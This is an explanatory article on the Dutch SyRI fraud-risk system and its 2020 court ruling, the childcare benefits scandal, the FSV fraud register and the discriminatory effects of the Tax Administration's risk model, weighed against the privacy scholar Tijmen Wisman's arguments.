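# Tijmen Wisman on the Dutch childcare benefits scandal and automated fraud enforcement

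## What were SyRI and the childcare benefits scandal, and who is Tijmen Wisman?

SyRI, short for Systeem Risico Indicatie (System Risk Indication), was a legal instrument that Dutch government agencies used to link their records and flag people and addresses for possible fraud. A court in The Hague struck down the law behind it in February 2020. In the childcare benefits scandal (*toeslagenaffaire*), a separate affair from the same years, the Tax Administration (Belastingdienst), which then paid childcare benefit as well as collecting taxes, wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud. It reclaimed their benefits, in many cases tens of thousands of euros, and the cabinet resigned over the scandal in January 2021. A different system from SyRI scored the parents' claims, but Tijmen Wisman, a privacy-law scholar who helped bring the case against SyRI, has argued that the two affairs grew out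 of similar practices.

Wisman is an assistant professor of internet law at the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam, where he teaches privacy, data protection and internet governance. He began his doctorate in 2010 and defended it in 2019. His thesis examined privacy and the Internet of Things, particularly the connected devices that European Union policy makes mandatory in homes and cars, such as smart meters and the emergency-call system eCall. His university staff page, *mr. Tijmen Wisman*, lists a 2013 article on "function creep", the spread of data to uses other than the one it was collected for, which was also a concern in the SyRI case. CPDP, a conference on privacy and data protection, introduces him as chair of the Platform for Civil Rights (Platform Burgerrechten), one of the organisations that sued, and reports that he helped write the summons and the legal argument. The university's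 register of outside posts lists him only as a current board member of the platform. That entry starts in January 2021, although by CPDP's account he worked on the SyRI case throughout.

### How a SyRI project worked

The government kept the workings of SyRI secret, so much of what the public knows about it comes from the judgment that ended it, The Hague District Court's *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020).

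The practice began before the law. In 2003 a group of agencies agreed to investigate benefit and tax fraud together and set up a steering group, the Landelijke Stuurgroep Interventieteams (LSI), whose members include the Tax Administration, the municipalities, the police and the public prosecutor. An early project, Waterproof, matched water consumption against household records in 65 municipalities to check whether people on social assistance had reported their living situation truthfully. The data protection authority criticised it, and investigators moved their record-linking into a closed environment that they called the "black box", which ran until 2010. Between 2008 and 2014 the LSI oversaw 160 joint projects, 22 of which used SyRI or a forerunner.

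SyRI got its own legal basis on 1 January 2014. The Leiden administrative lawyers Çapkurt and Schuurmans recount in *Komt een fraude-opsporingssysteem bij de rechter* (2021) that parliament had passed the bill without debate. The Council of State's advisory division and the data protection authority both objected to the amount of data in the draft rules. Lodewijk Asscher, then minister of social affairs, replied that the list of data was closed and that every agency had to assess whether its data were needed before each project. Six years later the court found those two safeguards too weak.

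A SyRI project began when two or more agencies formed an alliance and asked the minister of social affairs to run the system for them. The agencies eligible to do this were municipalities, the Tax Administration, the immigration service, the labour inspectorate, and the UWV and the SVB, the two bodies that administer social insurance. Their request had to state the aim, the data they would supply, and the risk indicators and risk model they wanted. The LSI advised the minister, who decided on the request, and a notice appeared in the Government Gazette.

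The agencies then handed over their files. The law allowed seventeen categories of data:

- work, trade, tax, property, pensions and debts;
- benefits and allowances, and grounds for excluding someone from a benefit;
- fines and other sanctions, and a person's record of compliance with the law;
- housing, identity, education, permits, and duties to take part in civic integration or return-to-work programmes;
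- health insurance, though only whether a person had it.

The court remarked that it was hard to think of personal data that fell outside the list.

The Inlichtingenbureau, a foundation that handles data exchange for municipalities, replaced names, addresses and citizen numbers with codes and ran the linked files against the risk model. According to the state, the model consisted of indicators, links and a cut-off point. Each indicator carried points, and the less likely it was to occur, the more points it earned. Only a case that reached the cut-off became a potential hit. The indicators stayed secret, but the government had given a few examples. One was a person who draws social assistance as a single householder and healthcare allowance as part of a married couple. Another was someone with several lock-up garages in one neighbourhood who registers several vehicles within a short time.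 The first example involves contradictory records that an official can check, but the second is merely unusual, which shows that an indicator could be very weak evidence of fraud.

When the model flagged an address, the Inlichtingenbureau decoded the hit and sent it to the labour inspectorate, where analysts looked for false positives, meaning people who had been flagged but had done nothing wrong. If the analysts dropped the case, they had to destroy the data within four weeks. If they thought it worth investigating, the minister sent a risk report to the agencies that had asked for the project, and the police and the prosecutor could request a copy. The report stayed in a register for up to two years. Nobody had to tell the person concerned, who could find out only by asking or when an investigation followed. An agency could not base a sanction on the risk report alone.

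Agencies launched five projects under the new law between 2015 and 2018. One was called G.A.L.O.P. II, and the others covered Capelle aan den IJssel, the Schalkwijk district of Haarlem, and the Rotterdam neighbourhoods of Afrikaanderwijk, Bloemhof and Hillesluis. At the hearing the state confirmed that it had used SyRI only in so-called problem districts. *Social Welfare, Risk Profiling and Fundamental Rights* (Appelman, Ó Fathaigh and van Hoboken, 2021) cites a June 2019 newspaper report that SyRI had not uncovered a single case of fraud. Several municipalities, including Rotterdam, stopped using it that year, according to Privacy First's *SyRI risk profiling*. Privacy First, which was a claimant, attributes this to pressure from the lawsuit.

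### The judgment of 5 February 2020

The SyRI coalition served its summons in March 2018. Privacy First's *SyRI algorithm system banned after court ruling* lists the members: the Platform for Civil Rights, the Dutch lawyers' committee for human rights (NJCM), Privacy First, a foundation for the privacy of psychotherapy clients, the trade union FNV, the National Clients' Council, and the writers Tommy Wieringa and Maxim Februari. The court heard all the members' claims except those of the two writers, who could not show that SyRI had used their data, and the council, which lacked legal personality.

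They relied mainly on Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private and family life, home and correspondence. A state may interfere with that right only if the law provides for it, the aim is legitimate and the interference is necessary in a democratic society, which includes being proportionate to the aim. Both sides agreed that SyRI interfered with private life, so the court had to decide whether the state could justify it.

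The court accepted much of the state's argument. It held that fighting fraud is a legitimate aim because it protects public support for social security, and that government should use new technology to do it. It also accepted that there was a pressing social need, citing figures the claimants had not contested of €153 million in social security fraud and between €500 million and €1 billion in welfare fraud. The claimants objected that SyRI had produced no results, but the court said the state did not have to prove in advance that the instrument worked. The court did not consider risk profiles, or aiming SyRI at poor districts, unlawful in themselves.

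The state lost because the law lacked adequate safeguards, and the lack of transparency mattered most to the court. The law contained no information on which facts pointed to a higher risk, what kind of algorithm the model used or how it had been validated. The state also refused to show the court the model, arguing that people might then adjust their behaviour. It described the model as a simple decision tree, but the judges could not check this. They accepted that SyRI did not use self-learning techniques at the time, but noted that the law left room for them. They also asked how people could defend themselves against a risk report without knowing what had produced it.

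The other two grounds were purpose limitation, the principle that data collected for one purpose may not be freely used for another, and data minimisation, the principle that an agency should process no more data than it needs. On these grounds, the ruling is narrower than summaries tend to suggest. The court found the law's stated purpose specific enough, but objected that the law allowed so much data to be used for that purpose without an independent check beforehand. Each agency judged only the need for its own files, and nobody had to judge whether linking all of them was proportionate. The LSI could give only non-binding advice, and its members had an interest in catching fraud.

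The court found only a risk of discrimination. Because SyRI combined large amounts of data with risk profiles, it could make links based on bias against people with low incomes or an immigration background. The judges had not seen the model, so they could not tell whether the state had dealt with that risk. Philip Alston, then the United Nations special rapporteur on extreme poverty, had written to the court in support of the claimants and spoke publicly of a "surveillance state for the poor". The judgment is strong authority for the view that the law lacked safeguards, but weak evidence that SyRI actually discriminated against anyone, since the court never examined a risk report.

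Legal scholars have found the court's reasoning unusual. The court used principles from the General Data Protection Regulation, an EU law, to fill in a test from the European Convention, which belongs to a different legal order. Appelman and colleagues think the court did not justify that step well enough and could have applied the regulation directly. Çapkurt and Schuurmans also ask why the step was necessary, but welcome the extra protection it gives.

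The court declared that the SyRI provisions had no binding effect. It left in place the more general article that allows the same agencies to exchange data to combat fraud. It did not order the state to disclose the risk models or destroy the data it had gathered, and it dismissed the claim that the Tax Administration had breached its duty of confidentiality. The government announced on 23 April 2020 that it would not appeal, according to ESCR-Net's *Nederlands Juristen Comité voor Mensenrechten et al. v. Netherlands*.

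### The childcare benefits scandal

Dutch parents pay for childcare themselves, and the benefit covers between about a third and 96 per cent of the hourly rate, depending on income and the number of children. The Tax Administration paid the benefit in advance and checked afterwards whether the family had been entitled to it. It could therefore discover a missing signature or an unreported change in income long after the money had gone to the childcare provider.

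All-or-nothing recovery turned such errors into disasters. Officials read the law to mean that a family that had not met every condition had no right to any of the benefit. If a family received €10,000 for a year, owed €1,000 as its own contribution and could prove it had paid only €900, the Tax Administration could demand the whole €10,000 because of the €100 shortfall. The benefits act of 2005 had no hardship clause to allow exceptions. The Council of State, the highest administrative court, upheld this reading for years, but in October 2019 it reversed itself and ruled that the Tax Administration could weigh proportionality case by case.

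Enforcement became tougher in 2013, after the broadcaster RTL Nieuws revealed that a gang had been bringing Bulgarians to the Netherlands to register briefly and claim healthcare and housing allowances. Parliament demanded stricter checks. The Tax Administration set up a team, the Combiteam Aanpak Facilitators (CAF), to pursue childcare agencies it suspected of helping parents cheat, and in many cases it treated all of an agency's clients as suspects. The team's best-known case involved a childminding agency in Eindhoven. A judge had found no fraud there in 2012, and visits to sixteen childminders in November 2013 produced no evidence of it either. The Tax Administration still classed 317 of the agency's clients as fraudsters in April 2014.

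The authorities also gave some parents the label "intent or gross negligence" (*opzet/grove schuld*), holding them culpable for the overpayment. These parents could not use the standard repayment scheme, under which debtors pay what they can for two years and the authorities then write off the rest.

The count of victims has grown with each inquiry. The National Ombudsman's report of August 2017 concerned 232 parents, all from the Eindhoven case. By the time the cabinet fell in January 2021, the usual figure was about 26,000 parents, for 2005 to 2019. According to DutchNews' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives*, a later parliamentary inquiry, which reported in February 2024, dealt with "tens of thousands" of parents between 2004 and 2019. DutchNews also reports that social workers removed more than 1,600 children from affected parents, though that number alone does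 not show how many of the removals resulted from the debts. The inquiry blamed the cabinet, parliament, the government services and the courts, and thousands of people were still waiting for compensation when it reported.

The two affairs overlapped in time:

| Date | SyRI | Childcare benefits |
|---|---|---|
| 2003–2005 | Agencies set up the LSI and begin linking records | The new benefits act takes effect without a hardship clause |
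| 2013–2014 | Parliament passes the SyRI law, in force from January 2014 | The CAF team starts work; 317 parents in the Eindhoven case become "fraudsters" |
| 2015–2018 | Agencies launch five projects; the coalition sues in March 2018 | The Ombudsman reports in August 2017; RTL Nieuws and the newspaper *Trouw* break the story in September 2018 |
| October 2019 | The court hears the case | The Council of State abandons all-or-nothing recovery |
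| 2020 | The court strikes down the law on 5 February; the state decides not to appeal | A parliamentary inquiry finds violations of the rule of law |
| 15 January 2021 | | The cabinet resigns |
| February 2024 | | A second parliamentary inquiry reports |

SyRI was separate from the systems the Tax Administration used for childcare benefits. SyRI ran under the minister of social affairs, only when agencies requested a project, and mostly in a few named neighbourhoods. The Tax Administration scored childcare benefit claims with its own tool, the self-learning risk classification model, and kept a separate register of fraud signals, the FSV. It also took part in SyRI as a member of the LSI, and could supply data, including data on allowances, and receive risk reports. A parent could therefore, in principle, have appeared in both systems. But the parents' debts came from the Tax Administration's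 own checks and recovery decisions, and it was using all-or-nothing recovery years before SyRI had a legal basis.

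## What does Wisman say the two had in common?

Wisman claims that Dutch agencies searched data people had supplied for other purposes, punished honest mistakes as fraud, passed lists of suspected fraudsters to one another, and kept their suspicions secret, so nobody could contest them. The claims come from a February 2020 interview about SyRI and a consultation response from about June 2021. Only the consultation response mentions the parents in the childcare benefits scandal, so applying the interview to them means checking whether what Wisman feared from SyRI happened to them.

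The SyRI coalition drew the link more directly in a 2020 letter opposing the WGS, a bill to widen data sharing. The coalition cited the benefits scandal as an example of the damage that secret data analysis could do. It called the analyses opaque and discriminatory and complained that the people affected still could not see them, according to Privacy First's *SyRI coalition exhorts cabinet*. Wisman commented on the same bill, but he discussed surveillance without suspicion and did not mention the parents.

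### Data that people had given for other purposes

The Asser Institute (2020), a centre for international law in The Hague, published its interview with Wisman on 4 February 2020, the day before the SyRI judgment. He said the case was less about privacy than about the rule of law, because the SyRI law set no meaningful limits on the agencies. They could reuse most of the seventeen categories of data without restriction, and people had no transparent way to find out how. Wisman compared this to the methods of intelligence services. He argued that the European Court of Human Rights does not, in principle, let a state process data on people with no link to an offence, and that the exceptions typically involve national security.

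The Tax Administration also reused data during the childcare benefits scandal, most clearly in FSV, its register of fraud signals. The Dutch IT magazine Computable reports that the Data Protection Authority found the register had no legal basis. Staff sometimes added someone to it only because a municipality had asked for that person's income data, a request unrelated to fraud. Colleagues could then consult the register when assessing tax returns, handling benefit applications or collecting debts.

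The two had less in common when it came to linking files. SyRI was meant to combine many agencies' records, which threatened people because officials could learn too much about their lives. The benefits service could not even assemble its own records, and many recipients suffered because officials knew too little about their cases. PwC's researchers had to search about ten systems to reconstruct one person's file for *Effecten Fraude Signaleringsvoorziening op toeslaggerechtigden* (2021), a draft report on the benefit recipients in FSV. Understaffed departments trusted a tick that another department had put in a system, without seeing the evidence behind it.

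### Honest mistakes treated as fraud

In the interview, Wisman cited a letter from state secretary Van Ark, who had acknowledged that social security law is enforced in the same way whether or not an offence is intentional. He said SyRI automated the search for mistakes in a country where anyone can struggle to fill in the forms correctly. A social worker in Rotterdam had told him that budget cuts had closed the helpdesks for tax and benefit forms in neighbourhoods where agencies now used SyRI. Wisman concluded, "Whether a signal is false or correct is not the main issue". Either kind of signal could lead to punishment for people who did not know they had done anything wrong.

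This part of the comparison fits the scandal best. Under all-or-nothing recovery, an official could correctly identify a small shortfall and still reclaim a family's benefit for the whole year, so a more accurate risk model would not have helped that family.

The benefits service did have a procedure for separating mistakes from fraud. Officials had to decide whether a signal deserved investigation and whether the person had a right to the benefit. If not, they had to decide whether the unlawful claim was due to intent or gross negligence, and then whether the resulting debt was too. PwC found people for whom officials had recorded no conclusion at each of these steps. Officials also departed from their own guideline on fines. For losses below €10,000, the normal fine was €300, or €1,500 in exceptional cases. More than 200 people, 41 per cent of everyone fined, were in this group, and most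 of them had to pay more than €1,500.

Wisman's point about SyRI, though, was a warning, since agencies could not base a sanction on a risk report alone. It was the Tax Administration that turned small errors into large debts. Many parents had made no error. For them, and for the families in the Eindhoven case whom officials classed as fraudsters without evidence, the false signal was the problem.

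Wisman also said that most "fraud" in social security happens because people don't know the rules or forget to report a change, or because the government makes administrative errors. He gave no figures for this. He proposed asking for the relevant data "at the gate" instead of building a surveillance system "at the exit". Childcare benefit did the reverse, since it was paid in advance and checked later.

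### Lists that travelled between agencies

In 2021 the interior ministry held a public consultation on new rules for the population register, the BRP. The ministry wanted to use profiles to find addresses in the register that looked wrong and send them to municipalities. Wisman responded as chair of Platform Burgerrechten. His response is undated, but the bailiffs' professional body, the KBvG, submitted its *Reactie concept Besluit BRP-Adreskwaliteit* (2021) on 1 June, which suggests he wrote his around then.

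Wisman objected that the draft rules did not restrict what municipalities could do with the addresses and seemed to set no date for deleting them. A list of doubtful addresses could therefore turn into a blacklist. He cited the recent example of innocent parents whom the Tax Administration had labelled "intent or gross negligence" and whose profiles had then ended up with municipalities.

FSV is the best-documented list from the scandal. The Tax Administration used it from late 2013 until early 2020, and a predecessor dated from 2001. The register held both proven and alleged fraud, including anonymous tips, reports from the public and businesses, and signals from other government bodies. The Data Protection Authority counted more than a quarter of a million people in it, including minors. In a debate in the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, the MP Van Baarle put the number at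 270,000. In the early years more than 5,000 staff could read the register, and many could also export it. The Tax Administration did not restrict access until 2019. PwC found more than 25 local copies on drives that the benefits service had supposedly cleared of FSV data.

Staff could record a person as a "perpetrator" in an FSV entry and tick a box for fraud before anyone had investigated. They could also add a "1x1" mark to identify the person to other departments as a fraudster. The benefits service passed lists of people with this mark to the Tax Administration's debt collectors. The collectors' 2014 instructions listed an FSV entry as a reason to refuse debt restructuring, on the principle that the state should not reward fraudsters by cancelling their debts.

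PwC examined 450 files and used them to estimate what happened to the 9,084 benefit recipients registered between 2014 and 2019:

| Situation | Estimated number of people |
|---|---|
| On a watchlist, which took changes to their benefits out of automatic processing for extra checks | 4,265 |
| On watchlists or exclusion lists without any further investigation of the signal | 2,635 |
| Had the "1x1" mark | 2,500 |
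| Had the "1x1" mark although an investigation found their benefits lawful | 100 |
| Refused debt restructuring, possibly because of the mark | 1,000 |
| Had certainly not committed fraud | at least 1,200 |

People stayed on the watchlist for five years on average, but being on it did not always harm them. Officials had not established fraud by about 3,300 of the people listed, and PwC found none of the effects it was looking for in about 1,125 of those cases.

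The estimates cover all benefits, including those for rent and healthcare, so they do not show how many parents who claimed childcare benefit were in FSV. Even if all 9,084 people had claimed it, they would be only about a third of the roughly 26,000 parents usually counted as victims. The benefits service's own entries in FSV therefore cannot explain most of the scandal.

There is less evidence about whether lists left the Tax Administration. PwC found about 100 cases in which officials had shared FSV entries with outside parties. Some of these parties had no data-sharing agreement with the Tax Administration, and a few were private. Ministers gave parliament a more reassuring account in the Ministerie van Sociale Zaken en Werkgelegenheid's *Misbruik en oneigenlijk gebruik op het gebied van belastingen, sociale zekerheid* (2023). They wrote that a separate PwC study had not shown that whole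 FSV lists had left the Tax Administration. They could not rule out that officials had passed on information about individuals, and in many cases nobody could trace this any more.

The two accounts are compatible because one concerns individual entries and the other concerns whole lists. Neither confirms Wisman's example, which was about the intent or gross negligence label and municipalities. The best evidence for his broader point comes from within the Tax Administration, where a suspicion recorded by the benefits service could later prevent someone from getting a repayment arrangement with the debt collectors.

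### Suspicions that nobody could contest

Wisman wrote in the BRP response that a match with a profile shows only a correlation. He expected many false positives and argued that people could defend themselves only if they knew why an agency had flagged them, as the court had held in the SyRI case. Against the usual defence of secrecy, that openness would help fraudsters, he argued that the BRP profiles would be used to find wrong addresses whether or not anyone had lied, and that people whose address is wrong by accident have an interest in being told.

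FSV had much the same problem. Aleid Wolfsen, who chaired the Data Protection Authority, said people did not know they were on the list, so they could not defend themselves or get their names removed. According to the Tweede Kamer's *Rapport Fraude Signalering Voorziening van de Belastingdienst*, the MP Pieter Omtzigt told parliament that they had not been allowed to know why they were on it, even though it had serious legal consequences for them. PwC estimated that the benefits service stopped payments to about 300 people on the day it registered them, with no sign of an earlier investigation and without first asking for their side. When officials did investigate and reach a conclusion, they did not tell 24 per cent of the people concerned what it was.

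The claim is less convincing for the debts. Parents knew that the Tax Administration was demanding repayment and could go to court. Many lost because judges long accepted all-or-nothing recovery. Openness about FSV might have let a parent challenge a false label, but it would not have changed the rule on repayment.

MPs from the liberal party D66 referred to Wisman's objections to the BRP plan in parliament in June 2022. The state secretary for the interior replied the following month, in the Tweede Kamer's *Wijziging van de Wet basisregistratie personen* (2022). She wrote that the profiles were simple decision rules drawn up by people, with no self-learning algorithm. One profile flagged anyone who had reported at least three changes of address in two years. In the pilot, officials had generally kept a profile if at least half of its hits led to a correction, so up to half of the addresses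 it flagged could have been right.

The ministry planned to keep the data for twenty years, even on addresses that no municipality had investigated, so that people could ask to see their data. It was still discussing with the municipalities whether they could notify people directly. The right to see the data is of little use to people who don't know that an agency has flagged their address.

### The benefits risk model in neighbourhood projects

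So far the comparison depends on similarities between a system that pooled agencies' data on whole neighbourhoods and one that scored individual benefit claims. In December 2022 journalists found an overlap between the two kinds of enforcement.

The investigation, Lighthouse Reports' *The Algorithm Addiction*, began when reporters working with the Dutch programme Argos asked the city of Utrecht, in a freedom of information request, whether it used algorithms to predict welfare fraud. The city did so only in Overvecht, a low-income neighbourhood, where it worked with national agencies under the LSI, the steering group that had also overseen SyRI. The reporters then found similar projects in dozens of other low-income neighbourhoods.

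The documents listed risk indicators. Agencies could flag a single mother on welfare for having a baby, or a resident for having a partner abroad. They also looked at age, gender, water and electricity use, vehicles, bank accounts and debts. Some project plans mentioned a "risk model" that the benefits authority used to pick out suspicious addresses. Lighthouse Reports later confirmed that this was the model from the childcare benefits scandal.

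A flag could lead inspectors to visit a family. A mother of three in Zaandam told the reporters that inspectors had barged into her flat and warned that she could lose her benefits if she did not cooperate. She said they went through the family's laundry, checked the electricity meter and asked whether her husband was having an affair.

Several of these projects continued after the SyRI judgment. The Overvecht project ran from December 2019 to March 2022 with the benefits service among its partners, according to van Lieshout and Linssen's report for the city, *Verdiepend onderzoek naar LSI-Overvecht* (2022). A project in Venlo's Klingerberg neighbourhood started in January 2021, almost a year after the judgment, according to the Gemeente Venlo's *Eindrapport Wijkgerichte Aanpak Venlo* (2023). Wisman told Lighthouse Reports that the coalition had mainly objected to opaque surveillance of unsuspecting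 people through the linking of their data, and that "after the SyRI ruling, these practices simply continued".

The ministers confirmed the link to the benefits model in January 2023. The benefits service had used the risk score as one of several elements in choosing addresses for LSI projects until mid-July 2020, so the confirmed use continued for about five months after the judgment. The ministers accepted that inspectors in an LSI project might have investigated people who later turned out to be victims of the scandal, but they had found no sign that the benefits service had singled out those parents as a group.

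The ministers rejected the comparison with SyRI. In an LSI project, each agency drew up its own list of suspicious addresses and uploaded it to a folder that the others could not open. A municipal project leader then selected the addresses that interested at least two agencies, and officials met to discuss them. The ministers called this human work, not an automated process. Civil servants were blunter in internal notes of June 2023 (Ministerie van Sociale Zaken en Werkgelegenheid, *Evaluatie LSI 2023*, 2023), calling the link the press had made between SyRI and the LSI unjustified.

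The ministry had a point about the method. Nobody pooled all the files, and LSI projects without SyRI had existed for years under the general data-sharing article that the court left in place. Minutes published by Rijksoverheid (2022) show that the steering group ended its own SyRI project after the judgment. But calling the method "human work" left out the score that had helped to bring some addresses up for discussion. Wisman's description of the projects is fair if it means secret, data-driven selection in poor neighbourhoods, but too strong if it means that SyRI itself continued. The parliamentary inquiry of 2024 also saw a connection, and its report to the Tweede Kamer uses both SyRI and the neighbourhood projects as case studies in a chapter on violations of fundamental rights in the fight against social security and benefit fraud.

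Carola Schouten, the minister for poverty policy, had responded to the journalists by promising an external review, which took until June 2024. Pro Facto's *Privacy en non-discriminatie bij samenwerking in de Landelijke Stuurgroep Interventieteams* (2024) examined four projects and drew on interviews with officials and outside experts. It found that the LSI paid a good deal of attention to privacy, but that its partners could not see how the others had selected the data they brought in. An official could act on an address without knowing what had made it suspicious, much as the debt collectors had done with the marks from FSV. Pro Facto also concluded that the LSI had too few measures against discrimination and did not check well enough whether apparently neutral criteria disadvantaged some groups. The review assessed whether the safeguards were adequate, so it did not establish how many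 residents inspectors had wrongly investigated.

By then the projects were already winding down. The tax and benefits services had joined no new ones since July 2021, because the finance ministry's data protection officer wanted a privacy assessment of the LSI as a whole. In November 2023 the Ministerie van Sociale Zaken en Werkgelegenheid announced that the partners would start no new neighbourhood projects for the time being. Lighthouse Reports' *Digital profiling of Dutch low income, minority neighbourhoods spirals* (2024) described this as a halt to all projects, but existing ones could continue. A year later the minister, Eddy van Hijum, wrote that no projects were still running. In 2025 the ministry renamed the LSI, partly because the old name had the wrong associations, and replaced the neighbourhood approach with projects on particular themes.

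## Did the risk indicators discriminate, and how much of the harm came from the algorithm?

At parliament's request, the government disclosed far more about the Tax Administration's risk classification model than it had about SyRI's. The documents it released allow readers to check the SyRI coalition's charge that the analyses behind the childcare benefits scandal were opaque and discriminatory. They are also relevant to Wisman's warning, in Platform Burgerrechten's response on the population register, that profiles based on correlations would flag many innocent people.

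### How the risk classification model worked

From April 2013 to November 2019 the Tax Administration ran the model every month, shortly before it paid out rent and childcare benefits. The finance ministry described the procedure in its *Analyse risicoclassificatiemodel Toeslagen*, published in April 2022. The model gave each draft decision a risk score, and officials then reviewed the highest-scoring claims by hand. They reviewed about 92,000 claims this way between 2014 and 2019, including about 26,000 for childcare benefit.

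Being selected for review could itself cause harm, although the model did not determine whether anyone had a right to a benefit. New claimants selected for review got no money until an official had finished it. Parents who had reported a change kept receiving the old amount during the review, according to a government study, *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* (2024).

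The model learned from examples of correct and incorrect claims. Analysts chose its indicators, and it kept adjusting their weights and cut-off values as the examples changed. It combined the indicators, so one could strengthen or weaken the effect of another. A claim's chance of selection also depended on how all the other claims scored.

A model that learns like this can reproduce bias in the choices of the officials who supply its examples. If they have checked one group more than others, they will have found more mistakes there, and the model may treat membership of that group as a warning sign. The 2024 parliamentary inquiry criticised the lack of any statistical correction for bias. The ministry itself concluded that random samples or control groups could have improved the method.

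The official list of risk indicators, *Indicatoren gebruikt bij het risicoclassificatiemodel voor kinderopvangtoeslag door de jaren heen*, includes the distance between home and childcare, the number of times a parent had moved, outstanding debts and the number of people registered at the address. The parents the model selected differed sharply from the average recipient. The figures below come from the ministry's analysis and its annex, *Overzicht van de analyse op de uitkomsten van het risicoclassificatiemodel Toeslagen*.

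| Childcare benefit | Selected by the model | All recipients |
|---|---|---|
| Had Dutch nationality | 79% | 96% |
| Average annual income of the claimant | €14,948 | €38,485 |
| Had a partner | 23% | 86% |
| Average social assistance payment | €1,172 | €123 |
| Median time since the citizen number was activated | 2 years | 28 years |

Income was itself an indicator. According to NL Times' *People with low incomes under extra scrutiny at Tax Service*, the Tax Administration acknowledged that low incomes had raised the score and high incomes had lowered it since at least March 2016. A statistical reason for this was that poorer families receive higher benefits, so they can end up with larger sums to repay. Even an accurate prediction of large repayments would therefore have concentrated the checks on the families least able to pay.

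The benefits model had no indicator for place of residence, but through income and household it reached people similar to those affected by SyRI's focus on poor districts. Of the thousand highest-scoring applicants in one month of 2019, 82 per cent had a family income below €20,000, compared with 7 per cent of the rest. About 31 per cent lived in the four largest cities, compared with 12.5 per cent of the rest.

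The evidence also supports the charge of opacity. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes the model as a black box even for the people who worked with it. The official who reviewed a claim could not see which information had produced the score, and so had to look for a problem without knowing why the claim was supposed to be suspicious. Parents who asked what was wrong with their claim often got no answer.

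### Dual nationality or no Dutch nationality?

According to the government's own documents, one of the model's risk indicators was whether a parent had Dutch nationality. The ministry gives the indicator's name as "Nederlanderschap Ja/Nee" (Dutch nationality, yes or no), and Amnesty describes it the same way. A parent with both a Dutch and a Turkish passport would have counted as Dutch. News reports have often said, incorrectly, that the model used dual nationality as a risk indicator.

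The confusion probably comes from a separate practice. The Tax Administration also unlawfully kept records of people's second nationality, as the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights explains in *Vooronderzoek naar de vermeende discriminerende effecten van de werkwijzen van de Belastingdienst/Toeslagen* (2022).

Dual nationals were still more likely to face a check. In 2014 the model selected 1.43 per cent of them, compared with 0.43 per cent of other recipients. One likely reason is the indicator for the age of a person's citizen number. According to the Tax Administration's own privacy assessment, this indicator was meant to determine how long someone had been in the Netherlands. Immigrants who had become Dutch could therefore score high on it.

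The Data Protection Authority ruled in July 2020 that the use of nationality in the model was unlawful and discriminatory, and imposed a fine in December 2021. The ministry later accepted that the citizen-number indicator also had a discriminatory effect. It added that nobody reached the top of the ranking on one indicator alone, and that a selected parent with one different characteristic would probably still have scored high enough to be selected. That may be true of the typical selected parent, but a single indicator could make the difference for parents near the cut-off. About 4,000 people without Dutch nationality had a childcare claim selected. The ministry cannot reconstruct how many of them the model would not have selected without the nationality indicator.

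### How many flagged claims were sound?

Wisman's expectation of many false positives rests on simple arithmetic. Take an invented example of 100,000 claims, of which 2 per cent are wrong. Suppose a model catches 60 per cent of the wrong claims and mistakenly flags 5 per cent of the sound ones:

| Invented example | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong claims | 1,200 | 800 | 2,000 |
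| Sound claims | 4,900 | 93,100 | 98,000 |
| Total | 6,100 | 93,900 | 100,000 |

About four in five flagged claims are sound, even though the model passes 95 per cent of sound claims. Sound claims are so much more common than wrong ones that the 5 per cent flagged by mistake outnumber the wrong claims the model catches. For even half of the flags to be correct, the error rate on sound claims would have to fall from 5 per cent to about 1.2 per cent.

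The real model seems to have done better than this. Officials reduced or stopped the benefit in 60 to 70 per cent of the claims it selected, according to the 2024 government study. This may be because it selected only the very highest scores. In 2014 it selected fewer than 3 per cent of recipients of foreign descent and a far smaller share of the rest. Selecting so few people usually produces fewer false alarms but misses more errors.

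But a reduction does not prove that the parent had made a mistake. The study's researchers sampled 600 childcare claims that the model had selected. Officials wrote to the parent for information in 448 of these cases and received no answer, or an incomplete one, in 221. They sent a reminder in only 71 of those, and in the rest they reduced or stopped the benefit without one. Some of the "errors" may therefore have been unanswered letters. Because the researchers chose the sample to cover different outcomes, these numbers do not show how often this happened overall.

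A wrong claim was also not necessarily fraudulent. The model was originally meant to find claims likely to contain errors, and the 2024 inquiry concluded that this purpose had become mixed up with the search for fraud. An official could not tell from a high score whether a parent had lied, misunderstood a form or forgotten to report a pay rise. Wisman's warning is therefore weak if a false positive means a claim that needed no correction, but much stronger if it means a parent who had not cheated.

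### The Institute for Human Rights study

The Institute began its study after dozens of parents complained of discrimination. It obtained data on everyone who received childcare benefit in 2014 (527,838 people) and 2018 (664,036 people). Most of the earlier investigations and many of the complaints concerned 2014. The Institute used 2018 for comparison because it was the last full year before the Council of State abandoned all-or-nothing recovery.

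The study counted people as being of foreign descent if they had a foreign nationality, even if they also had Dutch nationality, or if their citizen number indicated that they had arrived after 1 January 1989. It counted everyone else as being of Dutch descent. That included the Dutch-born children of immigrants if they had only Dutch nationality, so the study cannot show whether officials treated these children differently.

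The researchers compared four ways of selecting people for checks: the risk classification model, the CAF team's fraud investigations, a simple rule known as "high benefit, high risk" that picked out large claims, and checks before the final award. The last were the most common, with officials verifying details such as the hours of childcare used. The Institute also looked at who had received the intent or gross negligence label and who appeared in FSV, the register of fraud signals.

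| | Dutch descent, 2014 | Foreign descent, 2014 | Ratio of percentages, 2014 | Odds ratio, 2014 | Odds ratio, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk classification model | 0.33% | 2.69% | 8.2 | 8.39 | 5.74 |
| High benefit, high risk | 0.48% | 2.63% | 5.5 | 5.60 | 3.52 |
| CAF team | 0.07% | 1.05% | 15–16 | 16.10 | abolished |
| Final-award checks | 10.37% | 16.56% | 1.6 | about 1.7 | about 1.2 |
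| All four together | 11.03% | 21.38% | 1.9 | 2.19 | 1.33 |
| Intent or gross negligence label | 0.48% | 3.25% | 6.8 | 6.99 | 5.08 |
| In FSV at any time | 1.59% | 7.82% | 4.9 | 5.25 | 3.90 |

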